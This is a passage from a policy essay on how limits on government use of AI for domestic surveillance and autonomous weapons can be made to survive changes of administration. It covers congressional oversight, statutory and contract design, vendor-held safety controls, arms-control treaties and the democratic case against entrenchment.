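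The government has a serious reason for secrecy, because a foreign agent could sue just to find out whether they were under surveillance. But secrecy also means that the people a surveillance limit protects can almost never enforce it. Anthropic got into court because the government punished it publicly and it could measure its losses. Someone whose phone appears in a purchased file, and whose habits a model has summarized, would have no public punishment to challenge and no measurable loss.

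### How much has depended on leaks

The three big exposures of secret domestic surveillance, in 1974, 2005 and 2013, all began with insiders who talked to reporters. Before Snowden's leak in 2013, judges of the surveillance court, senior officials in two administrations and members of both intelligence committees knew about the phone records programme, but none of them stopped it. Within two years of the leak, a court had ruled against the programme and Congress had ended it.

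Leaks are still a poor substitute for oversight. Few officials will want to follow Snowden's example, since the United States charged him under the Espionage Act and he has lived in Russia since 2013. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that their loss had badly damaged national security. AI may also make leaks rarer, because if a model does work that once took hundreds of analysts, fewer people will know enough to reveal it.

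In 2015 Congress required the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release, which made leaks less necessary. Critics of the FBI's searches drew much of their evidence for the 2024 debate from opinions released under that requirement. For the March 2026 ruling, they again have to rely on newspaper reports and hints from senators.

### The congressional intelligence committees

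The law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures, and to report illegal activities promptly. The Justice Department sends the committees the surveillance court's important opinions. In extraordinary cases, the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders.

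Members of Congress who learn something troubling have few good ways to use it. George W. Bush's administration at first told only a handful of them about Stellar Wind, a warrantless surveillance programme. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe, and the programme continued.

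In March 2013, Wyden, a member of the same committee, publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so without revealing classified information.

Thirteen years later, Senator Wyden is in much the same position. In April 2026 the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, asked the administration to publish the March opinion within 15 days. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, published by Wyden's office, includes the text of their letter. The administration refused. So on 3 June Wyden (2026) wrote to every senator that he had left a classified letter about the "serious abuses" in a secure room, where they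 and their cleared staff could read it. In a separate letter to members of the House, he warned that several administrations had relied on a secret legal interpretation related to Section 702. He gave similar hints about Section 215 in 2011, and Snowden's documents later proved him right.

The intelligence committees can go further than sending letters by subpoenaing documents, holding up nominees or writing limits into the yearly intelligence bill. They rarely use these powers against a president of the majority's own party, and a member who causes trouble can lose their place on the committee. In January 2025, House Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner said Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Trump's home in Florida, while Johnson said the decision was his own.

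The Senate committee can also vote to publish classified information itself. If the president objects, the full Senate decides. The Senate has never overruled a president this way, but Democrats will control both it and the committee from January. The March opinion would be an obvious first document to publish.

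## Designs proposed to make AI limits last

Because presidents can weaken most watchdogs, a lot depends on how lawmakers write the limit. A week before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Rozenshtein argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that only legislation can "survive a change of AI supplier or the White House's occupant". Congress could tell the military which AI systems it may buy and on what conditions, or tell companies what they must build into the systems they sell. Castro, an analyst at the technology policy think tank ITIF, made a similar case in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). He also wanted the Pentagon to set out a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

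Statutes can fail too, so the details of the design matter. Six features could make a limit harder to remove or evade.

| Design feature | Case that tests it | How a hostile president could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the limit to a power or budget that Congress must renew | Guantánamo transfer ban | Persuade Congress to drop it at the next renewal |
| Fix the definitions | FISA's definition of electronic surveillance | Use a method that the definition misses |
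| Make waivers expire and require reports on them | Notice rule for firing inspectors general | Skip the report and accept the criticism |
| Put the same limit in several instruments | Interrogation rules | Change a text on which the other copies depend |
| Let the vendor control the system | OpenAI's safety software | Buy from a company with no such controls |
| Give organized groups a stake in the rule | Social Security | Wait until the groups lose interest, or buy them off |

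### Renewal, definitions and waivers

Congress passes a defence policy act every year, so a limit in that act is bundled with measures the president wants. In an article with Horowitz, Nguyen proposed using the 2027 defence and intelligence bills to enact the main parts of NSPM-11, including its surveillance ban and the Pentagon's new rules on autonomous weapons "once issued". Including the weapons rules is risky because Congress would be promising to protect rules in law before seeing them. If the rules turned out to be loose, tightening them would require another law.

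Congress could also make the limit a condition of a power that expires. For example, it could let agencies analyse Americans' data with AI for four years, under listed restrictions. Congress should make the underlying prohibition permanent and let only the permission expire, so that agencies would have to stop if Congress did nothing. Otherwise the prohibition could lapse too, as the rule requiring a court order to target Americans abroad did when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. The Guantánamo ban has survived yearly renewal since 2011, but voters cared about Guantánamo, and few follow rules on data analysis.

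Definitions matter just as much. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law, pointed out that OpenAI's published promise on "domestic surveillance" does not define the term. Tillipman wrote that a contract could treat incidental collection of information about Americans as surveillance whenever it was foreseeable, or regulate it through procedures, such as requiring analysts to report and delete the information.

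A fixed definition can also become outdated, as FISA's did once agencies could buy records instead of intercepting them. Political scientists such as Galvin and Hacker call this drift, where a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances do. A definition should stay current longer if it describes what an agency learns about someone, such as where she sleeps or which clinic she visits, instead of listing devices and methods.

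Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomed the 2026 defence act's requirement that the Pentagon report each waiver of Directive 3000.09, explain it and estimate how long it will last. A stricter law would end every waiver after, say, 90 days unless a more senior official renewed it.

Reporting rules have a poor record when a president is in a hurry. Obama released five Taliban prisoners without giving Congress the required notice, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without it, and both actions went ahead anyway. Congress could respond by making any waiver of an AI limit invalid until its committees have received the required report. An officer who acted without a valid waiver would then have no legal permission to rely on, and officers might worry about that more than a president would.

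### Several copies of a limit

By 2017, an executive order, a statute and the Army's field manual all limited interrogation, and a separate law banned cruel treatment. Trump's draft order would have revoked only the executive order. Nguyen's plan to enact parts of NSPM-11 would similarly put the same limits in both a memorandum and a statute.

Copies of a limit add little protection if they depend on one another. If the Pentagon loosened its weapons policy, for example, OpenAI's weapons clause would loosen too, because it depends on that policy. Each copy therefore needs to state the prohibition in full. The copies should also use the same wording, or government lawyers will cite the loosest version as evidence of what the others mean.

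### Controls held by the vendor

A company can enforce a limit with software. Tillipman thought the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's deal might be its safety software, which includes programs, called classifiers, that check requests or answers and can block forbidden ones. Without such software, according to CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, OpenAI could enforce the contract only by withdrawing from it.

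A company may not be able to enforce its limits even by withdrawing its model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

Vendor controls also last only as long as the customer tolerates them. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he hoped the quality of its models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. NSPM-11 has since barred vendors from holding the power to block systems the military depends on. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a contract clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's own policies.

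### Who would defend the limit?

The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted." His book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows reforms that benefit the general public but have no powerful interest group behind them. In *How to sustain reforms* (2008), Kelman summarized the book's main finding, which is that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way officials make policy. Kelman was not a neutral reader, because he had run the procurement reforms of the 1990s, one of the book's six cases.

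Airline deregulation, another of the six, shows how this can work. In 1978 Congress freed the airlines to set their own fares and routes and arranged to close the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled both. By the time the board closed, airlines had built their networks around the new rules. A later president who wanted the old system back would have had to recreate the board and overcome the airlines' opposition.

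Other programmes created their own defenders among the public. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, Lyndon Johnson was confident that the elderly would mobilize to protect Medicare. But results vary. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) note that Social Security recipients are at least as politically active as the general public, while Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a programme for poor families, appears to have discouraged its recipients from taking part in politics. Congress abolished that programme in 1996.

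People under secret surveillance are even harder to organize than those families, but limits on weapons could gain defenders more easily. Nguyen wants independent testing of military AI, with a dedicated test range and money for staff and computing. The laboratories and contractors that did this work would lobby to keep the testing rules, and programme managers would come to rely on the results.

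Employees and customers can also defend a limit, at least briefly. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. OpenAI published stronger language on surveillance within days. Tillipman objected that a chief executive was rewriting surveillance rules on social media in response to a backlash. The pressure worked because the deal was public, but the next change to a classified contract may not be made public.

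### From Nixon's order to a treaty and a law

When a treaty sets a limit, other governments might also object to dropping it. The most successful American example began on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons just as the American programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort", according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The programme included a laboratory in Maryland and an open-air test site in Utah, according to *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). Nixon also renounced toxins the following February, and the government destroyed its stockpile over three years.

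The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. In 1990 George H. W. Bush signed a law that made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents for use as weapons, punishable by up to life in prison. A president who withdrew from the treaty would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

The US ban on biological weapons has survived eight changes of party in the White House, but officials did not always obey it. In 1975 the Church Committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States kept its ban even after learning of this, probably because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for germs that were slow and hard to control.

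Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a mine-clearing charity, and Finland was due to follow on 10 January. Poland left on 20 February 2026 (Sandboxx, *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest group of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Each country had to give only six months' notice.

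All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and large majorities in their parliaments agreed, so the cause was a new threat, not a change of government. Destroying weapons usually makes a ban more durable, and Poland had destroyed its entire stockpile of mines by 2016. But mines are cheap and simple to make, and Poland, Finland and Lithuania all planned to start production.

Ukraine could not leave because the treaty does not allow a country at war to withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members declared in December that the treaty does not permit suspension, but they had no way to make Ukraine comply. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals cannot have caused many of these casualties, since none took effect until the last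 days of the year.

Autonomous weapons look more like landmines than like biological weapons, because armies facing a larger enemy want them and software is even easier to rebuild than a mine. A treaty might survive several American elections and still collapse when its members feel threatened. American presidents can also withdraw from treaties without a vote in Congress. In 2020 Trump withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which covers observation flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' warning that a defence act required.

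### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons is still some way off. On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit themselves to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

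The Swiss foreign ministry described the outcome more hopefully, as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A mandate to draft is more than the previous 13 years of talks had produced. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can still block the text. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some meetings to be cancelled that week.

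Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating limits on military AI outside the UN framework. Supporters of the landmine ban went outside it in the 1990s after talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons fell short. They got a strong treaty quickly, but the United States never joined it.

If the Geneva negotiators finish in 2028, the president who takes office in January 2029 would probably decide whether to join. Ratification would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is harder to get than the votes to pass a statute, and a president could then abandon the treaty more easily than a statute.

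### One limit drafted three ways

Suppose officials wanted to stop the kind of mass surveillance Amodei described. They could begin with this invented rule:

*No agency may use an AI system to identify, track or profile a person in the United States from bulk data without a court order for that person. Bulk data means records about more than 1,000 people, whether the agency collected, bought or received them. In an emergency, the head of the agency may waive this rule for seven days by notifying the congressional intelligence committees within 24 hours.*

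As a contract term, the rule would bind one agency's use of one company's model. The company would want access to usage logs, or at least a yearly audit by staff with security clearances. An executive order would apply the rule to every agency and every model, including those the government built. A statute could also set criminal penalties, cover contractors and require agencies to keep logs for the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot fire.

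Now suppose a new president takes office who wants to find the organizers of a protest movement from purchased phone locations.

| Test | Contract term | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | Stands until the contract ends or the parties amend it | The president can revoke it on the first day | Stands unless Congress repeals it, usually with 60 Senate votes |
| In meaning | The Pentagon's lawyers interpret it first | The president's own lawyers can narrow it in secret | The same lawyers interpret it, but Congress wrote the definitions |
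| In practice | Depends on whether the company can see the logs | Depends on officials the president appoints | Depends on auditors, courts and fear of prosecution |

The president would probably revoke the order first, since that takes only a signature. The contract would take longer. The Pentagon could move the work to another company's model the same week if it had one, because the term doesn't cover other vendors. If it had no substitute, it could keep using the first model and argue that it was tracking phones, not people. The company might never learn of this argument, and if it did, a court would normally award only money.

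Only the statute would seriously hinder the president. Repealing it would require a public debate about why the government wanted to track people without a court order. Getting around it with a secret legal opinion would be easier, so the drafters should anticipate the likely arguments. They could define "person" to include any phone or account that one person mainly uses. They could also make the law the exclusive means of analysing such data, as FISA did for wiretaps, and forbid agencies from having another government do the work for them.

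Even then, the people affected could rarely sue, because they would not know about the surveillance. Congress could require agencies to notify them after a few years and to get a judge's approval for any further delay. It would also have to give the Government Accountability Office an explicit right to see the logs, or intelligence agencies would resist. The hostile president could still order officials to ignore the law. Officials who obeyed would risk prosecution under a later administration, unless a Justice Department opinion had approved what they did.

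The rule would also make it harder to find an unknown bomber, because the agency could not get an order for a particular person and seven days might be too short. A new president would cite that example first when asking Congress to loosen the law. Allowing a judge to approve a search for an unknown suspect, limited to one place and a few hours, would weaken the argument for a wider exception.

### What a second copy adds

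The following calculation is purely illustrative. Suppose a controversial order has a 50 percent chance of surviving each change of party in the White House, while a statute has a 90 percent chance. After three changes:

Order: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or about 12.5 percent

Statute: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73 percent

At least one: 1 − (0.875 × 0.271) = 0.763, or about 76 percent

The 50 percent figure is far more pessimistic than the record of the average order, but most orders are not controversial. No dataset supplies the 90 percent figure either, though it fits the general finding that repeal is hard. In Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa expected Republicans to find it "surprisingly difficult" to repeal laws passed by earlier Democratic Congresses.

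The order and the statute share some risks, so the 76 percent figure, which is based on independent risks, is too high. A terrorist attack that persuaded Congress to repeal the statute would also give the president a reason to revoke the order. If there is a 20 percent chance of an event that removes both, and each has the same overall chance of surviving as before, the chance that at least one survives falls to 74 percent. The order then adds about one percentage point to the protection the statute gives alone.

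A statute can also help a matching executive order survive. Once Congress had limited interrogators by statute, Trump had less to gain from revoking Obama's order, and he left it in force. But an order that survives only because the statute makes revoking it pointless is a weak backup for that statute. An order's chances of surviving successive changes of government are also linked. One that has survived a hostile president has probably met with less opposition than most, so its chances at the next change should be better than 50 percent.

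These odds cover only whether the two texts formally remain in force. A single secret legal opinion could make both meaningless, and the calculation would still count them as surviving.

### Should today's majority bind tomorrow's?

The features that protect a limit from a hostile president also protect it from voters who have changed their minds. If a majority elects a president who promises autonomous weapons, it is hard to explain why a bargain struck years earlier should stop them. American law partly reflects this objection. Congress cannot pass a statute that later Congresses cannot repeal, and Levinson and Sachs explain that courts and scholars treat attempts to do so as illegitimate.

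None of the designs above would go that far. But Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians achieve much the same result through "functional entrenchment", shaping policy so that repeal becomes politically difficult. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. A testing programme that created its own lobby would work similarly.

The objection is strongest against limits that companies control, as the Pentagon argued in the Anthropic dispute. Rozenshtein, who was sympathetic to Anthropic, asked readers to imagine a different president in 2029 whose AI supplier refused to help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law. People who like Anthropic's limits would presumably want that president to be free to change suppliers.

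Defenders of entrenchment reply that stability has value of its own. A government that can commit itself to repaying its debts borrows more cheaply, and one that could commit itself to limits on surveillance might find it easier to recruit engineers or reach data agreements with allies. Posner and Vermeule (2002) went further and argued that legislatures should be allowed to bind their successors, within constitutional limits. That goes too far for rules on a technology that changes every few months, because a Congress that fixed rules for autonomous weapons in 2012 would have known very little about the weapons of 2026.

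A better reply, from Levinson and Sachs, is that a neutral starting point is hard to define. They cite a study in which a policy change that three-quarters of Americans supported had only a 39 percent chance of becoming law. Existing policy is therefore already hard to change, whether or not anyone intended this. Programmes such as Maven become hard to remove too, so a Congress that sets no limits on military AI also leaves later voters with something difficult to undo.

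They also warn that functional entrenchment can distort policy. Supporters of climate rules may choose tradable permits over a simpler carbon tax because permit holders will defend the scheme. Similarly, Congress might prefer elaborate testing requirements to a plain ban because testing companies would lobby to keep them. A public statute is more transparent, since voters can see it and campaign against it.

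The democratic objection is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. An agency that can find out who attends protests, talks to reporters or advises the opposition can interfere with how voters change their government, and the FBI and CIA files of the 1960s and 1970s show that this risk is real. A limit on that power helps keep later majorities free. A limit on autonomous weapons lacks this justification, so there is a better case for making Congress vote on it again every few years, with the old rule staying in force until it does.
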